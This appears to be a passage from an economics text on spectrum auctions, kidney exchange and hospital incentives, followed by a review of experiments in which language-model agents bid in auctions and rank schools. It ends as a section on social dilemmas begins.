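Several countries have tried to solve the exposure problem by letting companies bid on packages of licences. In a combinatorial clock auction, prices first rise round by round while companies say how many blocks they want at each price. They then submit sealed bids for packages, subject to limits based on their earlier choices. A computer finds the combination of bids with the highest total value, and each winner pays roughly what its presence costs the other bidders, as in a VCG auction.

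Vickrey pricing can produce very different prices for the same thing. Suppose two identical blocks are for sale. Ana bids 10 for one and 12 for both, while Ben bids 10 for one and 18 for both. Each wins one block. Without Ana, Ben would have won both blocks with his bid of 18 instead of one with his bid of 10, so she pays the difference of 8. Without Ben, Ana would have won both with her bid of 12 instead of one with her bid of 10, so he pays 2. Ana's price depends on Ben's losing bid for both blocks. By raising that bid to 19.50, he could have raised her price to 9.50 without changing his own price or what he won.

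Switzerland used this format in 2012. Sunrise paid about 482 million francs, while its larger rival Swisscom paid about 360 million for considerably more spectrum. Honest bids can produce such a gap, as Ana's and Ben's do, so it does not prove that Sunrise made a mistake. But all companies see the same prices during the clock rounds, so they cannot easily tell what they will owe at the end. A company with a fixed budget might bid less than its true values to avoid a bill it can't pay.

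*Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?* (Levin and Skrzypacz, 2014) shows that this format has many equilibria. In some, companies bid for less than they want, and in others they bid for more. In some predatory equilibria, companies bid to raise their rivals' costs. This is tempting because, as with Ben's extra bid, it costs the bidder nothing if he judges the limit correctly. A bidder therefore has to understand a complicated pricing rule and guess whether its rivals are trying to hurt it.

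New Zealand tried a simplified version in 2013–14, when it sold nine blocks for mobile internet. As Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions* explains, companies could bid for at most three blocks each, but one wanted only two, so the government auctioned the last block in an extra phase. Eight blocks sold for NZ$22 million each, and the ninth for NZ$83 million. The limit can explain this difference without any confusion among bidders, because it kept competition down for the first eight blocks but not for the last.

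### American auctions up to 2026

The FCC has held more than 100 auctions since 1994 and raised over $233 billion, according to figures collected in *Spectrum Auctions*. A 2021 sale of frequencies known as the C-band raised the most, $81.1 billion.

In June 2026, the FCC held its first spectrum auction in four years, offering 200 licences. Brome (2026), in *FCC Auctioning Off Abandoned Spectrum Licenses in Band 66*, notes that the FCC had first auctioned these licences in 2014, but they had since been abandoned. Seventeen companies qualified, and bidding ended after 22 rounds. Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum* reports that the proceeds were higher than expected and would mostly help replace network equipment from high-risk suppliers. By November, the FCC was preparing to auction the upper part of the C-band.

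The 2026 sale was a success by the usual measure, but it was needed only because an earlier auction had left frequencies covering more than 100 million people idle for over ten years. As with New Zealand's unused rights, a high price doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the spectrum.

### How much credit the design deserves

Auctions assigned licences faster than hearings and got them to willing buyers more directly than lotteries. How much the auction format mattered is much harder to tell, because no government has sold the same licences at the same time under two sets of rules. Demand for mobile phones also grew enormously after 1994, which would have raised licence prices under almost any format.

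Comparisons between countries suggest that auction format only partly explains prices. Crandall found similar prices under New Zealand's sealed bids and America's open ones. Klemperer notes that six European countries sold third-generation mobile phone licences in 2000 through broadly similar ascending auctions, but revenue ranged from about 20 euros per person in Switzerland to 650 in Britain. He attributes much of such variation to how many companies a sale attracts and how easily they can collude. Timing also mattered, because enthusiasm for telecommunications shares collapsed that year.

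Simulations can compare different rules in the same market, but researchers have to assume how people bid. Milgrom and Segal, in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, found that a clock auction like the FCC's achieves high efficiency and low prices when each owner has one station and bids honestly. Doraszelski and colleagues also found the reverse auction close to efficient, but concluded that the government would pay noticeably more once owners of several stations bid strategically. The evidence for the design is therefore stronger on choosing which stations to buy than on keeping the price down.

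## Kidney exchange in practice

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give them one, but the patient's body would reject it. Blood type is a common obstacle. Type O patients can take a kidney only from an O donor, while type A patients can take one from an A or O donor. A patient may also have antibodies against a particular donor's tissue.

Almost every country forbids paying for organs, so patients can't buy the kidney they need. In a kidney exchange, two couples swap donors. Suppose Ana and Ben each need a kidney, and their spouses are willing to donate. Ana has type A blood and her husband has type B, while Ben has type B and his wife has type A. Neither donor can give a kidney to their own spouse, but each can give one to the other patient.

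When Roth, Sönmez and Ünver wrote *Kidney Exchange* (2004), over 55,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor, and about 3,400 had died waiting in 2002. New England's hospitals had carried out only four swaps in three years, and there was no registry to help patient-donor pairs find each other.

### From trading cycles to short swaps

A patient who brings a donor is in much the same position as someone who owns a room and wants a different one. Roth and colleagues therefore adapted top trading cycles, with patients pointing to donors' kidneys instead of rooms.

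They also let patients point to the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. Suppose Ben most wants a kidney from Cleo's donor, and Cleo would accept a high place on the list. Ben gets that kidney, Cleo moves up the list, and Ben's donor gives to someone on the list. With suitable rules for choosing among such trades, honest ranking is a dominant strategy for patients. Doctors had already tried simple trades with the list, but worried about type O patients who had no donor. These patients would fall behind in the queue and get few kidneys in return, since most O donors can give directly to the person they came with.

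Top trading cycles can produce loops of any length, but long loops are hard for surgeons to carry out. They operate on everyone in a loop at the same time, because a donor whose own patient already has a kidney might back out. Each pair needs two operations, so a loop of ten pairs would need twenty at once. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver's *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* reports that New England surgeons preferred to start with swaps between two pairs. The surgeons also thought that patients should treat all compatible kidneys as equally good, which removed the need for ranked lists. Later programmes allowed slightly longer loops. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Activity*, the British programme produced 97 transplants in 2023–24 from 17 two-way and 21 three-way exchanges.

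Exchanges can grow longer if they start with an altruistic donor, someone who gives a kidney to a stranger for nothing in return. That donor gives to Ana, Ana's husband gives to Ben, Ben's wife gives to Cleo, and so on, until the last donor gives to a patient who has no donor. Surgeons can spread this chain over months because every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If Ana's husband backs out, Ben doesn't get that kidney, but his wife still has hers and they can join another exchange. One early chain produced ten transplants in eight months.

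Chains came to account for about 90 percent of transplants at the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange platform, according to *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019). Most of its chains had four or five transplants, but an altruistic donor with type O blood added only about 1.7 transplants to the total, because many patients in a chain would have found a swap anyway.

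### What patients have to understand

Patients and their doctors don't need to know how the matching software works. They supply blood samples, say what kinds of donor they would accept, and can still refuse a particular kidney when it is offered. A patient who claims she can't accept a kidney she would take mostly rules out exchanges that could have helped her. The National Kidney Registry (NKR) gives some preference to patients who are hard to match, but it judges this by blood and tissue type, so being fussy doesn't earn a patient that preference.

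This is much easier than ranking schools, where families have to list a favourite they may not get and trust that doing so is safe. A refusal can still hurt other people, because it breaks the whole loop. Agarwal and colleagues found that their simulation fitted the NKR's records best when they assumed that one in five proposed transplants failed when patients and doctors reviewed them, and that one in five of the rest failed in the final blood tests.

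### Hospitals that keep their easy pairs

The first designs treated patients and surgeons as the participants. As exchanges grew to cover many hospitals, the hospitals became participants too, according to *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014). A hospital can arrange the easy swaps itself and send only its hard-to-match pairs to the platform, and some hospitals were already doing so.

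Suppose hospital H has two pairs, *a1* and *a2*, each with a type A patient and a type O donor. Antibodies prevent the donors from giving to their own patients, but the two pairs can swap with each other. Elsewhere, pairs *b* and *c* each have a type O patient and a type A donor. Pair *b* could swap with *a1*, and *c* with *a2*. Four patients get kidneys if H sends its pairs to the platform, but only two do if H swaps them internally. Both of H's patients get kidneys either way, so even a small fee or delay is enough reason for H to keep its pairs.

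A real hospital has a stronger reason to keep its pairs, because the platform may fail to match them. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of a match for pairs like *a1* and *a2* at 80 percent. H can expect 1.6 transplants from the platform, compared with two if it does the swap itself, so a doctor who cares only about H's patients should keep both pairs.

No matching rule can completely solve this problem. *Mix and Match* (2010) cites a theorem by Roth and colleagues showing that if a rule arranges as many transplants as possible and gives each hospital at least as many as it could arrange alone, some hospital will sometimes gain by hiding pairs.

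In a simple example, seven pairs are in a row, and each can swap only with its neighbours. Hospital H has pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital K has pairs 2, 3 and 7. At most three swaps are possible, so one pair misses out. If that pair belongs to H, H can hide pairs 5 and 6 and swap them internally. The platform then does best by matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so all of H's patients get kidneys. If the pair belongs to K, K can hide 2 and 3 instead. The platform then matches 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, so all of K's patients get kidneys. Whichever hospital would lose out can therefore gain by hiding pairs, but if both do, 1, 4 and 7 have nobody to swap with, and four patients get kidneys instead of six.

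A platform could accept fewer transplants in return for honest reporting. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) cites a randomised rule that gives hospitals no reason to hide pairs and always achieves at least half the maximum number of transplants. No rule with that property can guarantee more than seven-eighths of the maximum. These are worst-case limits. For large pools, Ashlagi and Roth show that a platform can usually guarantee hospitals as many transplants as they could arrange alone while losing few transplants overall, and they propose a rule that encourages hospitals to report every pair. Agarwal and colleagues object that this rule assumes a fixed pool, while real pairs arrive and leave over time.

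Hospitals can also back out after a match. The Alliance for Paired Donation, another American platform, reported that some hospitals did internal swaps instead of the exchanges it had assigned them. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) points out that a hospital could pretend a donor had backed out of a chain and then use the kidney for its own patients.

The exchange rules were therefore safe for the patients they were designed for, but they let hospitals decide which patients took part. In the American spectrum auction, owners with several television stations could similarly decide which stations to offer. They could use this freedom to get higher prices, whereas hospital H may only be trying to do its best for its patients.

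### How many transplants the United States loses

Agarwal and colleagues used records of every American kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 to measure the problem. The official data showed which transplants were part of an exchange but not who had arranged it, so the researchers matched them to anonymous records from the three largest platforms by blood type, sex, tissue type, date and hospital. They found matches for about 94 percent of the platforms' transplants.

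They found that 62 percent of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital, without any of the three platforms. In these internal exchanges, 22.8 percent of type O donors gave their scarce kidneys to patients who could have taken another type, compared with 6.5 percent at the NKR. About half of the NKR's cases, but hardly any of the hospitals', involved patients whose antibodies made them very hard to match, which may justify using an O kidney.

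To estimate the number of lost transplants, the researchers simulated the NKR day by day, with pairs arriving, receiving offers and leaving, and varied the size of the pool. At its actual size, the NKR achieved 0.51 transplants per donor, compared with only 0.16 at the median hospital, which had an estimated nine donors a year. Nine donors would therefore produce between one and two transplants a year at the hospital, but between four and five in a pool as efficient as the NKR's.

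If every exchange had been as efficient as the NKR, the country would have had about 500 more transplants a year than the roughly 800 it had. This assumes that hospitals have the same mix of patients and donors as the NKR, which nobody could check because hospitals don't publish records of pairs they never match. Other assumptions about the mix gave estimates between 430 and 640. The researchers consider 240 a cautious estimate, about what they get if they count only hospitals that didn't use the NKR at all.

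Withholding easy pairs can't explain all of this loss. Small hospitals have the fewest chances to arrange swaps internally, so they should be the most eager to join a platform. Yet only about 30 percent of hospitals with 50 kidney transplants a year used the NKR, compared with 80 percent of those with 250. Cost is a likely reason, since the NKR charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for tests and staff time. Agarwal and colleagues put the value of a transplant to society at $1.1 million, far more than these costs, but a hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue and keeps much less as profit.

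Hospitals also differ in their aims and skills. Staff at Cornell's transplant centre said they took part largely to contribute to a national system. Some hospitals used optimisation software to find swaps, while others searched by hand.

### Points, subsidies and mandates

At the time of the study, a hospital's reward for entering a pair on a platform was in effect the chance that the pair would be matched. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the reward should depend on how many extra transplants the pair makes possible for everyone, which can be very different from the pair's own chance of a match.

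| What the hospital enters | Chance of a match | Extra transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic donor with type O | 93% | 1.74 |
| Easy pair, such as *a1* | 80% | 1.34 |
| Pair such as *b*, with few antibodies | 36% | 0.05 |

They propose a system in which hospitals earn points for the extra transplants they make possible and spend a point each time one of their patients gets a kidney. If H entered *a1* and *a2*, it would earn about 2.7 points on average, enough for more than the two transplants it could arrange alone. The platform can honour these points without reducing the total number of transplants. It has far more patients like the one in *b* than it can match, so it can choose those from hospitals with points.

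If hospitals earned points as soon as they entered a pair, they could enter sham pairs, so the platform should award points only after a transplant. It also has to decide how many points a hospital can owe. A strict limit can block useful exchanges, while a loose one gives hospitals less reason to contribute.

Evidence on how well points work in kidney exchange comes mostly from theory and simulation. Platforms have long rewarded a hospital that provides an altruistic donor by finding a kidney for one of its patients who has no donor. After 2014, the NKR began testing broader rewards for easy-to-match pairs. Hospitals found them acceptable, but that doesn't show that the rewards led to more transplants. A similar system did improve the distribution of food among American food banks. *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019) describes a credit system that makes honesty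 a dominant strategy for hospitals and maximizes the number of matches. However, it assumes that each pair stays for only one round and that the platform knows how many pairs each hospital usually receives.

Even good rewards would probably recover only part of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that poor rewards prevent 55 to 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond to rewards. They therefore recommend that insurers also cover the cost of taking part.

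Governments can instead require hospitals to use a national platform, as Britain, the Netherlands and Canada do. But a hospital might disguise an internal swap as two ordinary donations, or stop arranging exchanges. Suppose a hospital can match 30 percent of its pairs internally, a platform can match 50 percent, and the hospital values each transplant at $50,000. Without a mandate, the hospital joins the platform only if entering a pair costs less than $10,000. If the government bans internal swaps, the hospital joins at any cost below $25,000. Above that, it stops arranging exchanges, and the patients it would have matched internally go unmatched. A subsidy could prevent this by lowering the cost of joining.

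### Recent numbers and rules

American exchanges have grown since that study. Lentine, Smith and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that 23.4 percent of the 6,419 transplants from living donors in 2024 came through exchanges. That is about 1,500, up from around 800 in 2017. The increase doesn't show whether hospitals now withhold fewer pairs, because the total includes swaps that hospitals arrange internally. In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant counted 164 exchange transplants among adults in 2024–25, up from 149 the year before.

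The National Kidney Registry's total for 2024 was 1,744 transplants, more than the national number of exchanges. Its totals also include some direct donations and transplants through vouchers, which let people donate now so that someone else gets priority for a kidney later (National Kidney Registry, 2024).

The NKR has also attracted more compatible pairs, who could have a transplant without an exchange but may find a better match through one. Many bring type O donors who would otherwise give directly to their own patients. In early 2024, the NKR said these pairs were helping to cut the median wait for type O patients from 3.4 to 2.5 months. This fits the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that easy-to-match pairs add the most transplants.

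Since August 17, 2026, American rules have required hospitals to test living donors for HIV and West Nile virus within seven days of surgery, according to the National Kidney Registry (2026). Hospitals that coordinate an exchange now have another deadline to meet, and they may have to repeat the tests if an operation is postponed.

Exchanges still supply only a small share of the kidneys patients need. About 94,000 Americans are waiting for one. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that the number of kidneys from deceased donors fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade. Thousands of people had taken themselves off donor registers amid reports that surgical teams had begun removing organs from patients who still showed signs of life.

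## Experiments with AI agents in auctions and matching

Researchers can rarely tell from the records of hospitals and spectrum auctions why a participant acted as it did. An experimenter who uses AI agents can give each one a goal and have it write down a plan before it acts. The agents in these experiments are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In the auctions, each agent receives a written prompt containing the rules, the prize's value to that agent and an instruction to earn as much as possible. A program then extracts the bid from the agent's reply.

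### Bids below value

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in seven kinds of auction that economists had already tried on people. They measured how far bids were from the ones theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. The figures for people were reconstructed from published summaries. "Related values" means that if one bidder values the prize highly, the others probably do too.

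| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, unrelated values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, unrelated values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
| Clock, related values | 3.5% | 0.8% | no bids | too few bids |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did poorly in the same formats as people but made different mistakes. People in second-price auctions mostly bid too much, while about four-fifths of GPT-4o's errors were bids below its value for the item. Its bidding did not measurably improve when it was shown the results of earlier auctions.

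GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly in all three sealed formats. In the clock auction it stated the dominant strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so the researchers had no bids to record.

GPT-4o also tended to bid late, as people do on auction websites. In a simulated eBay auction with a fixed closing time, 63 percent of the decisive bids came in the last period. The share fell to 7 percent under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid.

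### A clock, or one more sentence

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, asked whether the methods economists use to make rules simpler for people also help AI agents. They deliberately chose four older models that still made mistakes. Each auction had three bidders, and each bidder's value was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. In the clock version, the price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders could not see when their rivals left.

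| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Overbids and underbids cancel out in these averages. Claude's sealed bids were typically about $2 above or below its value.

Underbidding by a few dollars costs little. If Ana values the prize at $40 and bids $35 against two honest rivals, she misses a profitable purchase in about 16 percent of auctions. This costs her an average of 38 cents per auction, out of an expected gain of almost $9. But some of the models' bids were $10 to $20 away from their values.

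In the Berlin experiment with people, most of the clock's benefit appeared to come from feedback. These models got no such feedback, because each auction started afresh and they could not see rivals drop out. Their improvement therefore better fits Li's explanation that a clock spares bidders case-by-case reasoning. However, a clock also asks bidders a series of yes-or-no questions instead of asking for one open-ended number, and the experiment with the models does not show which change helped.

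Changing an auction's format is often impractical, so Zhu and colleagues also tried adding text to the ordinary instructions. They did the same for deferred acceptance, with four students ranking four schools. The prompt included each student's true preferences and which schools most applicants seemed to favour. A school's popularity should not affect where an honest student ranks it.

Each list's error is the share of school pairs in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent schools on a list gives an error of 17 percent. The average error was 4.2 percent, equivalent to one such swap in every four lists.

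| Text added to the instructions | Average error in bids | Average error in rankings |
|---|---|---|
| None | about $3.20 | 4.2% |
| A reason why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| An outline of the possible outcomes | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| "What will the others do?" | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| "What do the others think you will do?" | $3.87 | 9.1% |

In the auction, the reason was that a bid decides whether you win, not what you pay. In the matching task, it was that a rejection only sends your application on to your next choice, which is what distinguishes deferred acceptance from Boston's old rule. Adding this explanation reduced the error to the equivalent of one swap in roughly eighty lists.

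Prompts to think about opponents mostly made the models' decisions worse. Under a strategy-proof rule, a participant's best choice doesn't depend on what opponents do, but a model asked to predict them may conclude it should respond to the prediction. The models shaded their bids further, as if to undercut their rivals. Asking them to imagine being rejected by their first-choice school also raised the average error in their rankings to 7.8 percent, and Gemma's from 2.6 to 12.7 percent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such prompts give a model material for strategic thinking without helping it reach the right conclusion.

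One prompt about opponents did improve bids. It stated that all bidders were rational and knew this about each other, and asked whether there was a strategy they would all settle on. The average error fell from $3.16 to $2.13.

The evidence that the two helpful additions improve bids is weaker than the table suggests. Both passed their planned statistical test, but they narrowly missed the usual threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts the researchers tried in the auction. Averaging over only four models can also hide the effects of a change that helps one model and harms another. For example, telling bidders to imagine their sealed bid as the price at which they would leave a clock auction helped Gemma a lot but harmed Gemini.

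The matching experiment also included a step-by-step version that is obviously strategy-proof, which was possible because the schools' priorities contained no cycles. According to Zhu and colleagues, nobody had tested such a version before, with people or AI agents. It produced no ranking errors, but this is misleading because the measure can miss wrong answers. Suppose Ana prefers East, and the clearinghouse asks whether North is her favourite. If she wrongly says yes, she goes to North immediately. The record then contains only one school, so no two schools can be in the wrong order.

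When the researchers checked each answer instead, they found errors in 8.2 percent of Claude's decisions, 1.4 percent of Gemma's, and none of the other two models'. In most of its errors, Claude turned down its favourite school. These are percentages of decisions, not of pairs of schools, so they do not show whether the step-by-step version reduced mistakes.

### Better bids without better reasons

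Each bidder had to write a plan of at most 50 words before bidding. The most common plan in the sealed second-price auction was to bid just below one's value to keep a profit margin. This is sensible if winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction it only risks losing the prize. GPT-4o wrote plans to bid below its value about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

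When a model's plan named an amount, the model almost always bid that amount, so most mistakes came from choosing a bad plan. One might therefore expect better bids to come with better explanations.

The models' written plans and their bids did not change together. Adding a sentence about what a bid decides cut the average error by more than a dollar, but none of the 600 plans written after reading it mentioned this point, and the plans stated the payment rule correctly no more often than before. When models were prompted to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that mentioned a worst case rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids barely changed.

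These short plans don't show a model's actual reasoning, so any explanation is partly a guess. Most likely, once the instructions state that a bid does not set the price, a model has less reason to leave a profit margin. It can then switch from "bid a little less than my value" to "bid my value" without working out why the second plan is better. A short plan also has to describe what the bidder will do, which leaves little room for reasons.

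Part of the gap could come from the researchers' method of searching the plans for particular phrases. To check this, they had another language model read about 2,600 plans from older and newer models and look for any explanation of why honest bidding is safe. It found one in only 2.7 percent of the older models' plans.

In the clock auctions, too, Claude left within about 40 cents of its value on average, whether or not its plan stated the rule of staying until the price reached that value. People in the experiments on deferred acceptance also often ranked honestly without understanding why they should. An owner should therefore check whether an agent bids well by testing its bids on cases with a known right answer, rather than rely on how convincing its explanations are.

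### A correct proof for the wrong auction

Zhu and colleagues reran the auctions with four more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the ordinary instructions, the models' average error was only about $0.03, so the helpful sentences could barely reduce it further. Many of the models' plans contained a short proof that honest bidding is dominant. In 45 percent of the plans, the model that checked them found an explanation of why honest bidding is safe.

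Then the researchers replaced the paragraph about payment with a menu description, the kind that had helped people understand deferred acceptance. It said that the highest bid by any other player would be the bidder's "price to win", and that a bidder who bid more than this would win and pay that price. The rule was the same, but the description no longer used the words "second-highest bid".

Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by $8.70 on average. In 145 plans, mostly written under this description, it derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which with three bidders is two-thirds of the bidder's value. Values averaged $24.50, so bidding this way would produce an average error of about $8.20, and the misreading therefore accounts for nearly all of the model's error. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were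 unaffected.

The older models had mostly applied a rule of thumb from first-price auctions. Claude Sonnet 5 solved the first-price auction correctly but used the answer where it did not apply, so a reader who checked only the algebra would have missed the error.

Who loses from this mistake depends on how many bidders make it. If Ana bids two-thirds of her value against two honest rivals, she loses about a quarter of her expected profit. If all three bidders use the same model and all make this mistake, the one with the highest value still wins, but the price is a third lower than if they had bid honestly, so the bidders gain at the seller's expense. A seller would have to test the wording on the models that bidders are likely to use, because the bidders might have no reason to complain.

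### Five matching rules against free negotiation

AI agents could also negotiate directly, without a clearinghouse. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared two forms of negotiation with five matching rules. Each market had five applicants and five places, and everybody knew everyone else's preferences. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with five sets of preferences in three settings: a job market, high-school admissions and nursery places. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 21,000 markets.

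In one form of negotiation, the experimenters paired applicants with companies or schools at random in each round. In the other, applicants chose whom to write to. They could chat or apply formally, and the market closed when everyone had a match or after 30 rounds.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable outcome in at least 86 of every 100 markets for every combination of setting, preferences and model. Negotiation with random partners did so in at most 60. When applicants chose their partners, the number was usually below 70, although it reached 99 or 100 for a few combinations.

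Efficiency followed a similar pattern. A serial dictatorship with a random order was efficient for the applicants at least 99 percent of the time, compared with at most 46 percent for negotiation with random partners. Negotiation with chosen partners again did well in some cases. With one set of preferences, GPT-5.2's markets were efficient 88 percent of the time. But to rely on this, a designer would have to know in advance that the preferences suited negotiation.

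Under each of the five rules, applicants submitted only a ranked list. The instructions explained the procedure without naming it or saying whether honesty was the best strategy.

| Rule | Strategy-proof | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | close to 100% in most markets |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher with GPT-5.2 |
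| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | somewhat lower than deferred acceptance |
| Boston's old rule | no | far lower than the others |

The researchers compared their agents with the students in the first laboratory test of the adjusted rule, using the same two markets, in which some applicants could gain by misreporting. There, 95 percent of AI agents were honest under ordinary deferred acceptance and 87 percent under the adjusted rule, compared with about 55 and 70 percent of the students. The AI agents were therefore more honest under both rules, and they were most honest under the strategy-proof one, unlike the students. (Freer and colleagues later found hardly any difference between the two rules among parents.)

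Top trading cycles doesn't fit this pattern. It is strategy-proof, but Gemini agents were less honest under it than under the adjusted rule, which is not strategy-proof. Their mistakes also made the outcomes less efficient. In some versions of the job market, fewer than half the assignments under top trading cycles were efficient, although all would be if everyone were honest. With two of the five sets of preferences, deferred acceptance was efficient more often than top trading cycles, even though it doesn't guarantee efficiency. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents did not fully understand the more complex procedure, or reasoned too much about strategy.

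### Rules that capable agents can exploit

Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets of AI agents may need strategy-proof rules even more than markets of people do. An agent that understands the rules will be honest if they are strategy-proof, but may exploit a loophole if they have one.

The results under Boston's old rule support this. Agents who misreported often got a place they liked better than the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. People also misreport under that rule, but less skilfully. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Hoshino and colleagues describe, many subjects misreported but didn't find the misreport that would have helped them most.

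Evidence from the adjusted rule is less clear. Some AI agents tried to manipulate it, but few gained, and many got a worse place. An agent that looks for a loophole and misjudges it may do more damage than one that never looks. The experiment doesn't show what GPT-5.2 could find with extended reasoning, which was switched off. It also doesn't show whether manipulation increases with ability, because it compared only two models and did not vary how capable they were.

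The experiment also made manipulation as easy as possible by telling each agent everyone's preferences. In a real city, a family's agent would have to estimate which schools would fill up. That would hinder manipulation more under the adjusted rule than under Boston's old one, where knowing which schools are popular may be enough to manipulate successfully.

GPT-5 mini, by contrast, bid within about 0.1 percent of the equilibrium in the first-price auction, even though that format is not strategy-proof. If all bidders are that good, a seller has less need for strategy-proofness as a protection against confusion. However, the equilibrium bid is only the best bid if the rivals play the equilibrium too, and in this experiment the rivals were copies of the same model.

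As agents improve, participants may therefore have less need for strategy-proofness to spare them difficult calculations, because their agents can do them. But if some participants have much better agents than the rest, strategy-proofness may become more important for stopping them from profiting at the expense of others. This protection would be most valuable in a market like the one Pathak and Sönmez modelled, where strategic families compete with sincere ones, but Hoshino and colleagues did not test such a mixture.

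Voting offers a more direct way to measure how well models find loopholes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 600 small elections under five voting rules. The model sees its own preferences and everyone else's ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could have cast. The test can therefore distinguish a model that misses a lie that would help it from one that lies when no lie would help. The paper includes some reference calculations but no results for actual models.

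### Familiar rules, wording and the age of the models

Language models are trained on many textbooks and lecture notes that cover second-price auctions and deferred acceptance. Some of Hoshino and colleagues' agents named the mechanism or its dominant strategy although the prompt mentioned neither. Their truthful reporting may therefore come partly from memory, and they might do worse under a new strategy-proof rule. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that a designer could publish clear explanations of a new rule so that future models learn how to behave under it.

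Disguising a familiar rule can test whether a model relies on memory, but only if the model doesn't recognise the rule. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of well-known games without changing the possible moves or results. The models played about as well as before, which suggests that they were reasoning. However, they often recognised the original game, so memory could still have helped. Familiarity can also mislead models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, applied a textbook answer to an auction it didn't fit.

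Small changes in a prompt can affect an agent's behavior even when they have nothing to do with the rules. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 was less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the three were mathematically identical. Zhu and colleagues told some bidders to avoid risk. This should not affect bids in a second-price auction, because bidding honestly is a dominant strategy for anyone who prefers more money to less. But the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, and in the matching task the same instruction raised ranking errors from 4.2 percent to about 19 percent. An owner who asks an agent to be careful with money could therefore make it bid worse. Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek risk made it bid $8.40 too much on average.

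Two models can also respond very differently to the same prompt. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran one strategy-proof auction 30 times with each of two models from Meta's Llama family. The winning bid equalled the bidder's true value in 1 of 30 runs with the older model and in all 30 with the newer one. The object went to the bidder who valued it most every time, so the older model's errors did not reduce efficiency.

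The same experiment at first made the newer model look less honest than it was, because the program that extracted the bids took the first number in each reply, which was sometimes only a step number in the model's reasoning. In Zhu and colleagues' clock auctions, matching exits to the wrong bidders similarly made the newer models' errors look about ten times larger than they were. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tries to separate such faults from real mistakes. It gives small reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid in an auction where winners pay what they bid. A simple calculation then gives the best bid, and the researchers can check whether an error came from the model or from how they read its answer.

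These experiments provide limited evidence about current agents because the models are old. The four in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and even the more capable ones now have stronger successors. Advice such as adding a sentence about safe rejections is therefore most useful to people who run small or old models, perhaps because they are cheap. For newer models, the average error under one set of instructions is a poor guide to the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 would have passed any test that used the standard description of the auction, but it underbid by a third when one paragraph was rewritten.

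## Experiments on social dilemmas, with people and with AI agents

In a social dilemma, the dominant strategy is the selfish one, so a participant's mistake can help the group.

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Ana and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, Ana's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
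| Ana defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ana cooperates, she gives up 1 and Ben gains 2. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get by both cooperating.

The public goods game extends this to larger groups. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have 1 each and can put it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally. Each contribution returns only 0.5 to the person who made it, so each person ends up with more by keeping the money, whatever the others do. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5. If only Ana keeps her money, she ends up with 2 and the others with 1.

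### Kindness or confusion

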